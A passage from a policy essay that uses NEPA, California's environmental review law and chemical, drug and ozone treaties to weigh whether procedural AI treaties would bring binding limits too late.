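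Other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, may account for part of this fall, but Ruple and Capone judged that such factors could not explain all of it. Their starting point may be too high, however, because a company that expects to bargain has a reason to ask for more than it wants. That would make the fall look larger than it is. The figures are also predictions, and Culhane's results are a reason not to treat them as measurements of what came out of the wells.

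Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, compared 16 new regional land-use plans from the Bureau of Land Management, the largest federal landowner, with the existing rules. Under the new plans, the area open to unrestricted off-road driving fell by 67 percent, and the area open to drilling on the least restrictive terms fell by 26 percent. The expected numbers of wells and jobs rose slightly, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

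Ruple and Capone call these results preliminary. They ran 14 tests and counted a result as significant if it had less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, without correcting for the number of tests. Under a strict correction, which divides the 5 percent by 14, only the fall in off-road driving acreage remains significant. Nearly all of that fall (408,564 of 410,493 acres) was already in the drafts, so comments on the drafts can't have caused that part. The Bureau may have anticipated criticism, or it may have wanted new rules anyway, since that is the usual reason for revising a plan.

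A third study comes closest to having a comparison group. In 2005 Congress exempted certain oil and gas wells from review, mainly in fields already developed. Capone and Ruple (2017), in *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions*, collected the exemptions and short assessments that one Wyoming office issued from 2011 to 2014, and added the 13 full statements from the earlier study. The table covers the exemptions for developed fields, which were by far the most common kind.

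| Level of review | Decisions | Average wells per decision | Acres disturbed per well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | 77 | 3.6 | 8.31 |
| Short assessment | 82 | 11.7 | 4.45 |
| Full statement | 13 | 3,619 | 2.70 |

An exempted well disturbed almost twice as much land as one that went through a short assessment, mostly because its roads and drilling site took up more space. The real difference may be larger, since 33 of the 77 exemptions left out pipelines, power lines or other facilities.

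But nobody assigned these projects to their level of review at random. A field of several thousand wells can share roads whatever its level of review, so the full statements are hard to compare with the rest. The difference between exemptions and short assessments is more informative, although it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The published totals for the full statements are also inconsistent, since dividing the acres by the wells gives about 0.5 acres per well, not 2.70, though the ranking is the same with either figure.

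Only one of the 82 short assessments ended with the office refusing every well the company had proposed. The reviews seem to have changed where and how companies drilled much more often than whether they drilled. Such reviews are worth having for a technology whose harm depends on those details. They would help much less if building the technology at all were dangerous, as many supporters of early limits believe about the most advanced AI systems.

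### Delay, lawsuits and what they prove

The White House council found that full statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, with a median of three and a half. The final documents averaged more than 600 pages. The median time fell to under three years for statements completed from 2021 to 2024.

Lawsuits are rare across all NEPA decisions but common for large energy and transport projects. John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated that opponents took about one NEPA decision in 450 to court between 2001 and 2013, but that figure includes a huge number of minor decisions. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson looked only at 355 large energy and transport projects that required full environmental impact statements, and found that 28 percent of them faced lawsuits. Among solar projects, the share was nearly two-thirds.

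Critics of NEPA say it delays projects without protecting much. They argue that officials who expect lawsuits write longer documents to satisfy judges, and that solar farms wait as long as oil fields. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster building, found that agencies won about 80 percent of the appeals that courts decided between 2013 and 2022, and that these cases ended on average about four years after the agency published its review. On this view, the challengers achieved little besides delay. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Bringing NEPA Back to Basics* proposes giving agencies more freedom to judge which actions are serious enough for a full environmental impact statement.

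Defenders reply that a faster review can produce a worse project. *Bulldozing Infrastructure Planning and the Environment through Trump’s Executive Order 13807* makes that argument against the 2017 streamlining, predicting lower-quality infrastructure and unnecessary damage. Rushing a review may not save time either. Of the 16 land-use plans that Ruple and Capone studied, three needed a supplement to repair a defective review. Drafts of those three appeared about 443 days sooner than the others, but the plans took 363 days longer to finish. Ruple and Capone acknowledge that three plans are a very small sample. Critics also blame NEPA for some delays that come from staff shortages, other permits and companies changing their plans.

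Agencies' win rate in court is weak evidence for either side, because it doesn't distinguish agencies that improved a project beforehand because they feared a lawsuit from those that merely wrote a longer document. In both cases, the agency wins and the lawsuit looks like a pointless delay.

For AI, a long review could turn a procedural duty into a substantive one in practice. At the growth rate Erben and colleagues report, the largest training runs would become at least 500 times larger during a four-and-a-half-year review, so a developer that had to wait that long would effectively face a ban. People who think AI development is too fast might welcome this, but governments would probably start granting exemptions, as Congress did for oil wells.

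### California adds a duty to mitigate

In 1970, California passed its own version of NEPA, the California Environmental Quality Act. It covers the decisions of state and local agencies, including permits for private buildings. It requires the same kind of study but adds a substantive duty. An agency must not approve a project with significant environmental effects if feasible alternatives or safeguards would substantially reduce them. Feasibility includes considerations of cost, time and technology. If serious harm would remain even with every feasible safeguard, the agency can still approve the project, but it must explain in writing which benefits outweigh the harm.

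The duty can be enforced against a reluctant agency. When California State University planned to expand a campus on a former army base, its trustees refused to help pay for roads and other off-campus works that would have reduced the effects, saying they had no legal power to do so. In 2006 the state's supreme court rejected this argument and ruled that the trustees could not use it to call the safeguards infeasible. Under *Robertson*, a federal agency could have described the same safeguards and declined to pay for them. Since 1989, California agencies have also had to set up a programme to check that developers carry out promised safeguards, which addresses part of Karkkainen's complaint about NEPA.

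A stronger duty gives opponents more grounds to challenge a project. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the University of California, Berkeley, should have studied the noise that students might make in a planned housing block. The legislature changed the law within months, and in 2025 it exempted most new housing inside existing cities. Legislators responded to the burdens of California's stricter law much as Congress did to those of NEPA, by narrowing its scope.

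California's rule would be a plausible middle course for AI. An agreement could require developers to study a system before release and adopt every feasible safeguard, without setting a limit on the remaining risk. The EU AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk is already close to this. The difficult cases would be those where no feasible safeguard is good enough, because California's law then lets the project proceed with an explanation.

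### Why agencies took the duty seriously

NEPA had force because agencies expected trouble if they ignored it. According to the Wyoming study's background material, federal staff sometimes preferred a short assessment to an exemption they were entitled to use, because the exemption might be challenged in court and take longer. Several conditions made that fear reasonable, and an international AI agreement would lack most of them.

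A court can stop a pipeline by cancelling its permit, but an American company needs no federal permit to train an AI model, so a judge would have no approval to cancel. An agreement could require governments to create an approval step by forbidding training until the developer has filed its assessment. The duty would still be procedural as long as officials checked only whether the assessment was complete.

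Outsiders can also sue, and they often care more about the outcome than the agency does. Under a treaty, usually only governments can bring a case, and they may prefer to stay on good terms. The Aarhus committee accepts complaints from the public but can't stop a project. National AI laws don't necessarily let outsiders sue either. In California, for example, only the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks SB 53's publishing and reporting rules. Even with a right to sue, American challengers would have to show a concrete injury that is about to happen. That is much easier for someone who hikes through a threatened forest than for someone who fears what a future AI system might do.

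American judges can halt work while a case continues, but they are more hesitant when the government cites national security. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training off California, even though the Navy had not written a full environmental impact statement. The Court held that the need for realistic training outweighed the possible injury to whales and other marine mammals. Governments would surely make similar claims about advanced AI.

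Publication makes the lawsuits possible, because challengers need to know what the agency found and what it left out. The 2005 exemptions required no public notice, and some offices made people file formal requests to learn which wells those offices had approved. Governments would keep much of an AI assessment secret, and a redacted version might lack the passages challengers need.

The specialists Taylor studied worked inside the agencies that made the decisions. An agreement could require governments to employ people who can read a safety assessment critically, which is probably the easiest condition to reproduce. But most of the people who understand the newest systems work for the companies that build them. They would need protection if they contradicted their employers, and without courts or a public to act on their warnings, they would have less of the leverage Taylor described.

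NEPA also works alongside laws that do set limits. In 1972 a court halted the Tellico Dam in Tennessee because the federal agency building it had not written an adequate impact statement. In late 1973 the court found the finished statement adequate and let work resume. By then, a biologist had discovered a small fish, the snail darter, in the river. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act that December, and in 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly complete dam because the act forbade federal agencies to destroy an endangered species' critical habitat. NEPA had only delayed the dam, while the ban stopped it until Congress granted an exemption in 1979. If an AI agreement set no limits, an assessment that revealed an equally serious danger could delay a system, but the developer could lawfully finish it after meeting the assessment and disclosure requirements.

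## How does a procedural treaty come to impose limits?

A court could stop the Tellico Dam to protect the snail darter because Congress had passed a second law that contained a ban. Between states, a new ban usually takes a new treaty, which each government then has to ratify. A treaty can avoid this by listing what it covers in an annex that states can add to later. The main text sets out duties for everything in the annex, such as a duty to stop producing it. Experts examine a candidate, the member states decide whether to add it, and the duties already in the text then apply to it.

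Two chemicals conventions and the UN drug treaties work this way, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a related procedure for tightening its limits. Their records differ widely. Since 2006, one convention has failed to list a mineral that its own experts recommended listing, while another has listed every chemical its experts recommended.

### Asbestos and the consensus rule

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 covers international trade in hazardous chemicals. Once a chemical is listed, each party must say whether it will accept imports of it, and exporting countries must make sure that their companies respect that decision. This procedure, known as prior informed consent, does not itself ban the chemical.

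A government that bans or severely restricts a chemical to protect health or the environment must notify the convention's secretariat. A review usually starts once notifications have come from two regions of the world. The Chemical Review Committee then checks whether each ban or restriction rested on a scientific evaluation of the risks under that country's conditions. A developing country can also propose a pesticide product that is causing harm in its fields, even if it has not banned the product. If the committee finds that the case meets the criteria, it recommends listing and drafts a guidance document. The COP makes the final decision, which requires consensus (Rotterdam Convention, 2023).

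Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the only kind of asbestos that the convention does not cover. Its fibres cause lung cancer, but builders in many countries still use it in roofing and pipes. In 2006 the parties agreed that it met the criteria for listing, but Canada, Russia, India and several others refused to list it. Canada still objected in 2011, along with Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Canada later dropped its opposition and banned asbestos at home in 2018, but the deadlock continued. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025) reports that Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India and Zimbabwe disputed the case for listing it in 2025. Belarus had only just joined the convention. The six cited the mineral's economic importance, which is not one of the criteria, and a lack of evidence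 about its health effects.

Those six states made up less than 4 percent of the convention's 167 parties. If a three-quarters majority had been enough and every party had voted, blocking the listing would have taken 42 states.

The parties to the Rotterdam Convention listed two pesticides in 2025, carbosulfan and one form of fenthion, after delays of about ten years. The text of the carbosulfan decision made the listing effective for every party on 22 October, less than six months after the meeting. Eight other candidates were not listed. Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency* quotes a Kenyan campaigner who counted six meetings at which states had blocked the listing of the weedkiller paraquat.

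Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), from a news service that follows environmental talks, explains why some governments fight so hard over a duty to share information. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats pesticides on the convention's list as highly hazardous, and governments have separately set a goal of ending the use of such pesticides in farming by 2035. Argentina also complained that private certification bodies treat a listing as a ban, which shuts its farmers out of some markets. Observers doubted this because certifiers had often flagged the same pesticides before the convention listed them.

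Whoever is right, governments resisted a procedural duty because they expected it to have the effects of a limit. This weakens the premise that states agree to procedural duties more readily. An AI treaty could meet the same resistance if listing a kind of system only for notification led insurers or customers to refuse to deal with the system's developers.

### Attempts to get round the veto

Opponents of the consensus rule have tried to change it for years. In 2015, the parties set up a working group to study the blocked listings. After a handful of states again blocked the listing of chrysotile in 2017, Arthur Frank of Drexel University called the result "the tyranny of the minority", as quoted in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*.

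Adding a chemical to the existing annex takes consensus, but states can adopt a new annex by a three-quarters vote. In 2019 they used such a vote to create a compliance committee, which ended 15 years of negotiations, according to SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment agency. In 2023 reformers proposed another new annex, for chemicals that had met the criteria but failed to win consensus. The consent procedure would have applied to these chemicals among the states that ratified the annex. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority. Kazan-Allen, who campaigns against asbestos, blamed commercial interests led by the Russian asbestos industry in *UN Convention Defiled*, but the size of the opposition suggests that other governments also wanted to keep their veto.

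In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed letting the parties drop any item they had not settled after three meetings, which would have removed chrysotile from the agenda, but it withdrew the idea. Brazil wanted a new committee to examine the convention's effectiveness, including the work of its experts, but most parties rejected that, and they agreed instead on more training and information. Chrysotile went onto the agenda of the next meeting, due in 2027.

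### How the Stockholm Convention eliminates a chemical

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 deals with persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that last for years, build up in living things and travel far from where people used them. Parties must eliminate the production and use of chemicals in Annex A and restrict those in Annex B. Annex C covers chemicals that industry releases by accident. The steps for adding a chemical are in Article 8 of the treaty, which the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) reproduces:

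1. A party proposes a chemical, and a review committee of 31 experts applies the screening criteria: persistence, accumulation in living things, long-range transport and harmful effects.
2. The committee writes a risk profile. It asks whether the chemical, because it travels, is likely to do enough harm to warrant global action. A lack of full scientific certainty is not a valid reason to stop here.
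3. The committee writes a risk management evaluation, which compares possible controls and considers their social and economic effects.
4. The COP decides whether to list the chemical, in which annex and with what controls.

The committee therefore considers costs only after it has found that the chemical is dangerous enough. If the committee rejects a proposal twice, the party that made it can ask the COP to overrule the committee.

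When consensus fails, the COP can list a chemical by a three-quarters majority of the parties present and voting. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Amendments* page, a party then has one year to declare that it can't accept the listing, and otherwise the listing binds it. When joining, a party can instead choose a rule under which a new listing binds it only once it ratifies that listing. China, India and Russia have all chosen this rule.

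The Council of the European Union reported that the convention began with 12 substances and covered 37 by mid-2025. By then the COP had listed every chemical the committee recommended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). The experts did not always agree, and they moved the pesticide endosulfan forward by majority vote at all three stages.

Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, one of the latest additions, show how long the process takes. They make plastics flexible and cool metal while machines cut it. The committee found in January 2022 that they met the screening criteria and adopted the risk profile that September, according to *Persistent organic pollutants POPs policy information*, a British government page. It approved a management evaluation in October 2023 but needed another year to settle which chemicals the group included. The COP listed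 them in May 2025, and the depositary, the UN office that keeps the treaty's records, sent the formal notice on 16 December 2025 (United Nations, *Amendments to Annex A*, 2025). For parties that have not opted out, the listing takes effect a year after the notice, almost five years after the committee's first finding. Some exemptions last until 2041.

Governments grant exemptions to reach these agreements. By default the exemptions expire after five years, and the COP can extend them. But in 2025 governments asked for many exemptions that the committee had not reviewed or had thought unnecessary. The European Union asked others to stop the practice, although it had itself sought defence exemptions for the chlorinated paraffins.

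The parties also corrected a listing for the first time that year. They had agreed in 2023 to eliminate UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight. The airline industry had assured the committee that it was switching to substitutes, but the chemical then turned up in sealing tape and adhesives affecting nearly 4,000 aircraft, with 8 or 9 grams in each. The COP reopened the entry and added a temporary exemption. The parties had loosened a limit that proved too strict within two years of adopting it, much faster than critics of early limits usually assume.

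### Majority votes on drugs

Under the UN's Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, the 53 member states of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can decide by simple majority which drugs to restrict. The convention limits listed drugs to medical and scientific use, and requires licences for producers and yearly estimates of each country's needs. A government or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose a change to the schedules, the convention's lists of restricted drugs. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence then assesses whether the substance is liable to similar abuse, and has similar ill effects, to drugs already listed. WHO sends its recommendation to the Commission for a vote.

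In December 2020 the Commission voted by 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, which holds the drugs that states considered most dangerous and least useful in medicine. It rejected WHO's other cannabis recommendations. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so the treaty still limits it to medical and scientific use. The decision applied to every party, including those that had voted against it and the much larger number that had no seat on the Commission. A state that objects to such a decision can only ask another UN body, the Economic and Social Council, to review it.

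The 1971 convention on psychotropic substances, which covers drugs such as LSD and amphetamines, makes new controls harder to impose. The Commission needs a two-thirds majority to list a drug and may weigh economic, social and legal factors. A party can decline some of the controls in exceptional circumstances, but it must still apply a minimum set. Experts can restrain governments under this system too. When China proposed controls on ketamine, WHO advised against them because hospitals in poor countries depend on the drug as an anaesthetic, and in 2015 the Commission put off a decision.

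### Tightening limits on ozone-depleting substances

Adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. But if the protocol already covers a substance, the parties can bring forward its phase-out or deepen the cuts through an "adjustment". At least every four years, panels of scientists, engineers and economists report on the ozone layer and possible substitutes, and any party can then propose a new schedule.

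The parties must first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If they can't, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds all parties six months after the formal notice, and a state that objects can avoid it only by leaving the treaty. In 2007, for example, the parties brought forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a class of refrigerants, by about ten years. They have made their adjustments by consensus so far, but every government negotiates knowing that the others could vote.

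### Which features turn a finding into a limit?

| System | What experts examine | How states decide | Way out for one state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam Convention | Whether bans in two regions rested on sound risk evaluations | Consensus only | Blocking the decision | Countries accept or refuse imports |
| Stockholm Convention | Persistence, accumulation, transport and harm, then controls and their costs | Consensus, or three-quarters of those voting | Opting out within a year, or not ratifying if it chose that rule | Elimination or restriction, with exemptions |
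| 1961 drug convention | Whether abuse and ill effects resemble those of listed drugs | Simple majority in a commission of 53 states | None, apart from a request for review | Medical and scientific use only |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | The state of the ozone layer, substitutes and costs | Consensus, or two-thirds including majorities of both groups | Leaving the treaty | Earlier or deeper cuts |

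A treaty's decision rule matters a great deal, and the pesticide chlorpyrifos provides something close to an experiment. In 2025 the parties to the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions met together in Geneva, with largely the same governments present. They agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention, but within days they failed to agree under the Rotterdam Convention even to share information about it when they trade it. Russia objected to the Rotterdam measure and could block it alone, whereas under the Stockholm Convention the other governments could have called a vote if only one had objected.

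The Stockholm decision also came with a long list of exemptions for particular crops and pests, and a state could still opt out afterwards, whereas the Rotterdam meeting had no comparable way to satisfy an objector. A state that cannot refuse a decision later has more reason to block it at the meeting, so drafters who abolish the veto may have to offer exemptions or an opt-out in return. The drug treaty of 1961 offers neither, but most governments already wanted strict controls when they negotiated it.

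Most importantly, a vote to list a substance can limit it only if the treaty already attaches a limit to the list. The Rotterdam Convention has more than doubled its list, from 27 chemicals to 56 by Earth Negotiations Bulletin's count, but a listing still requires only information and consent. The other three systems restricted particular substances from the start and later extended or tightened those restrictions. None of the four turned a purely procedural treaty into one with limits through listing alone.

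Supporters of putting procedure first could still use the mechanism, but their first treaty would have to say what happens to a listed item, even if the list started empty. Governments would then be accepting a substantive duty before they knew what it would cover. Persuading them to do this is harder than persuading them to accept a duty to report.

### Consent, capture and items that never leave

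Some governments object that listing binds them to rules they never accepted. The usual reply is that they accepted the procedure when they joined, and the Stockholm opt-out gives them a second chance to refuse. But accepting the procedure does not make later decisions binding in every legal system. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on permitted uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide, was not enforceable law in the United States. The court saw constitutional problems in letting an international meeting make American law. Adjustments have a firmer legal basis because Congress has told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own schedule when the protocol's schedule speeds up. An AI treaty would probably need similar legislation in every major country.

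An opt-out would also weaken an AI treaty more than a pesticide treaty. If one country keeps using a pesticide, the others still prevent most of the pollution by stopping. But listing a dangerous AI system as banned achieves almost nothing if the only country able to build it opts out. The treaty could delay a listing until the main AI powers had accepted it, but each of them would then have a veto.

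The experts are also a concern, because governments nominate them and industry supplies much of what they know, as the mistake over UV-328 showed. Brazil has complained that the Rotterdam committee relies on poor-quality national bans. The Stockholm committee's autumn 2025 session had 109 observers and 30 members in attendance. The danger is greater in AI because developers hold so much of the expertise and evidence.

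The existing treaties have partial safeguards against capture. The Stockholm committee circulates its drafts to all parties and observers, and the treaty does not allow health and safety information to be treated as confidential. The COP also makes the final decision, so a captured committee cannot impose a limit by itself. But it could block one by never recommending it, so the right to appeal to the COP is valuable.

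Governments can also weaken a committee by leaving its seats empty. In 2025 Russia and Belarus blocked the nominations from Central and Eastern Europe, and 16 posts stayed vacant across the two conventions and a related convention on hazardous waste. This tactic is much less effective if a treaty lets the remaining members decide and lets sitting members stay until someone replaces them.

Critics are right that lists rarely shrink. Cannabis spent 59 years in the strictest schedule, and WHO's committee did not formally review it until 2018. Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention has a detailed procedure for adding a chemical but no matching one for removing it. Leaving a chemical on the list may do little harm, since its toxicity does not change. But a listed AI system might become safe once researchers found a reliable safeguard, or banning it might become pointless once everyone had a stronger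 one.

One remedy is to make listings expire unless the parties renew them, as the Stockholm exemptions do. But under a consensus rule, a single state could then end a limit by blocking its renewal. Requiring a review every two years but keeping the limit in force unless a majority removes it would protect better against that, though it would also leave mistaken limits in place for longer.

### What could an AI list contain?

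An AI annex could list a capability, a training method or a class of system. The table uses the worry raised earlier about AI that does AI research without human direction.

| Type of item | Example | Evidence that an item is present | How a developer might avoid the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Completing a stated AI research project without human help | Tests of the finished system | Training it to fail the tests, or testing it without its usual tools |
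| Training method | An AI system launches changes to its own training without a person's approval | Training code, logs and interviews with staff | Having an engineer approve every change unread |
| Class of system | Models above a stated amount of training computation that can start training runs | Chip records and the system's design | Staying just below the threshold, or adding the ability after release |

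A committee could adapt the Stockholm sequence. For screening, it might ask whether a system with the listed feature could cause severe harm, whether the harm could reach other countries, and whether anyone could undo it afterwards. It would also have to ask how strong the evidence is, since a capability shown in a test deserves more weight than one that researchers only predict. The risk profile would then estimate how likely the harm is with existing safeguards. The committee would wait until the last step to compare possible controls, from notification to a ban, and to count the benefits that people would lose.

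The rule on scientific uncertainty would need careful wording. Listing would come too late if the committee had to wait for proof that a self-improving system had caused a disaster, but if any plausible story of disaster were enough, governments could list whatever their rivals were building. Under the Stockholm test, which falls between these standards, significant harm must be "likely" but need not be certain. Experts could still disagree for years about whether an unprecedented harm is likely.

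The 1961 drug convention's method of comparing new substances with those already listed might be easier to apply. Once an AI system was on the list, the committee could ask whether a new one had similar abilities and dangers, and evaluators could test this by giving both systems the same tasks. Negotiators would have to agree on the first entry themselves, because there would be nothing to compare it with.

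### Why molecules are easier

A pure chemical has a fixed identity. Chlorpyrifos has the registry number 2921-88-2 everywhere, and any competent laboratory can confirm that a sample contains it. The chemical also behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

Chemists have trouble listing groups of chemicals, and those cases are a better guide to AI. The entry for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins defines them by carbon chain length and either chlorine content or formula. The committee thought it had settled this definition, but delegates reopened the question at the 2025 COP, and the talks continued after many of their specialists had gone home. Brominated dioxins are even harder to list. In theory the group includes up to 4,200 compounds, and researchers have data on only some of them. The committee could not agree on a risk profile in 2025, and members from India, China and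 the Maldives found the evidence unconvincing. The Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)* put a revised draft on the agenda for September 2026.

No agreed formula defines an AI capability, and a test's result can depend on how evaluators score it, as METR's trouble in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Users can also change what a system does by giving it new tools or more computing time. A committee might therefore clear a model in March and find in June that the same model has a listed capability.

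Makers of illegal drugs exploit narrow definitions by slightly altering a controlled molecule so that drug schedules no longer cover it, then selling the result. Authorities have identified more than a thousand new psychoactive substances since about 2009. Some countries now ban whole families of related molecules, which prevents much of this evasion but can hinder legitimate research. AI developers could change a training method at least as easily, and a broad definition could likewise hinder ordinary software research.

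Parties to the Stockholm Convention must try to find old stores of listed chemicals and destroy them as they become waste, which is slow and expensive but possible. Nobody can recall published model weights, however, so a listing for an open-weight model would have to come before release, when the committee has the least evidence about how people will use it.

Time may be the greatest difficulty. If training computation keeps growing at least fourfold a year, as Erben and colleagues report, the largest runs would use about 900 times as much computation by the time the listing of chlorinated paraffins takes effect as they did when the committee made its first finding on them. The 1961 drug treaty allows faster action. While WHO is still assessing a new substance, the Commission can order states to control it provisionally as if it were in Schedule I. An AI treaty could allow similar controls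 that lapse after a few months unless the committee confirms the danger. Developers would lose some time to false alarms, and governments would have to trust the committee enough to accept a temporary limit before it had finished its work.

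## Does starting with procedure bring binding limits too late?

If the first AI treaty contains only duties to report and assess, states will have to negotiate any limits later, and someone may build a dangerous system before they finish. Supporters of early limits see this delay as the main flaw in starting with procedure.

### What could go wrong in the meantime

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a technical reason to adopt binding limits soon. Verifying a compute cap depends on tracking chips, and the longer states wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread, more suppliers will be able to make them, or AI systems will begin to speed up their own development. Some of these changes could make a ban impossible to verify. A cap adopted in 2032 might therefore achieve less than the same cap adopted in 2027, even if every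 government wanted it by then.

The objection is also political, because a weak treaty lets ministers tell voters that they have acted. Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist, argues in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) that governments sometimes deliberately create bodies without real powers to hide a failed negotiation and relieve the pressure for a serious one. One of his examples is the UN Forum on Forests, set up after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* cites his work and a review of climate policy by Isak Stoddard and colleagues, who partly blame the climate convention's lack of concrete duties for late cuts in emissions.

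Each year of waiting gives AI companies more customers, investors and employees who would lose something under a cap, and so more allies in opposing it. Governments whose diplomats have spent years on the first treaty may also be unwilling to negotiate a second.

The claim about exhausted political will is the weakest of these, because a first treaty can also create political will by giving some officials a permanent job, an annual meeting and a reason to keep asking for more. But the technical argument doesn't depend on this claim. If the dangerous step comes before the second treaty, binding limits will be too late whatever caused the delay.

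### An appeal with a deadline

The best-known call for early limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September during the UN General Assembly. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on outright prohibitions, or red lines, for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, eleven former heads of state and ministers, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

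The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list of prohibitions, but its examples include letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons, and developing systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. It chose 2026 because its organisers expected effective action to become harder, both technically and politically. They also described a more modest goal for the end of the year, in which either the General Assembly would take up a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would announce treaty talks. Binding limits would come later even if that goal were met.

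By late November 2026, states had not reached the agreement that the appeal asked for. A General Assembly committee approved a resolution on AI that month by 79 votes to 57, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). But the vote is little evidence of how much states support limits, because Russia had proposed the resolution, it excluded military uses, and the dispute was mainly about sharing technology with developing countries and preventing monopolies, as the Russian news site CNews reported.

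On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His target date is eleven months after the appeal's deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. These aims are mostly procedural.

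Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, have gone on for years without producing limits. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework convention whose parties decide by consensus. Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the parties instead gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord, without promising that it would be binding. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, complained that states had settled for talk for the fourteenth year. Yet the convention's structure doesn't rule out early limits. In 1995 it produced a ban on blinding laser weapons before armies had put them into general use, although military powers had much less to lose from that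 ban than from limits on autonomous weapons.

### Acid rain, ozone and climate

In three well-known cases, states began with a framework convention and added numerical limits later. The delay in each case starts on the date states adopted or signed the convention.

| Problem | Framework convention | First protocol with limits | Gap until adoption | Gap until entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
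| Air pollution across borders | November 1979 | July 1985 | 5 years 8 months | 7 years 10 months |
| Ozone layer | March 1985 | September 1987 | 2 years 6 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Climate change | May 1992 | December 1997 | 5 years 7 months | 12 years 9 months |

In the 1970s, Norway and Sweden blamed acid rain from other countries' power stations for killing fish in their lakes. They wanted binding cuts in sulphur emissions. Britain and West Germany refused, so the 1979 convention on air pollution committed its parties to monitoring, research and consultation, and only loosely to reducing pollution "as far as possible". A joint network of measuring stations tracked the sulphur, and modellers used weather data to work out which country had emitted it.

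West Germany went from opposing sulphur limits to supporting them in 1982, after its own scientists reported that its forests were dying. In 1984, ten countries formed what became known as the "30 percent club" and promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent. Twenty-one countries signed the 1985 protocol, which bound its parties to make that cut from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join. By 1993, the protocol's parties had together cut their emissions by more than half.

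In *European Acid Rain* (1993), the political scientist Marc Levy found that the joint research had changed what some governments thought was in their interest by revealing damage to their own soils, lakes and forests. The regular meetings then made public which governments had accepted the cut and which hadn't. Levy called this "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that display bets at a racetrack. It embarrassed the governments that held out and helped their critics at home. But he thought that much of the 1985 protocol recorded cuts its members had already made or decided on for other reasons.

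In 1985, negotiators of an ozone treaty tried to include limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators that damage the ozone layer. The United States and its allies wanted to ban most CFC spray cans, which they had largely given up already. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its own factories were not close to reaching. Each side had proposed the rule that would require it to change least. They instead signed a convention on research and information exchange, along with a resolution calling for talks on a protocol, if possible by 1987.

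Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 froze consumption of the main CFCs and required developed countries to halve it by the end of the century. Researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later stressed that governments had acted before the science was settled. Supporters of early limits on AI want governments to do the same. The parties to the protocol repeatedly tightened its limits, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

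The European Community wanted the 1992 UN climate convention (UNFCCC) to contain a binding target for carbon dioxide. The United States refused, and the convention ended up with a weakly worded aim that developed countries should return to their 1990 emissions. The Kyoto Protocol gave those countries binding targets, about 5 percent below 1990 on average, but only for 2008 to 2012, starting sixteen years after the convention. The United States never ratified the protocol, and China had no target under it. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly 30 percent between 1992 and 2005, when Kyoto entered into force.

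The Paris Agreement of 2015 moved back towards procedure. Each party must submit a new pledge every five years, explain it and report on progress, but it chooses its own target and does not break the treaty by missing it. The pledges for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, counted only 13 of the 195 parties that met that deadline. The UN's climate secretariat gave the others until September, and by the end of that month 64 parties had submitted pledges.

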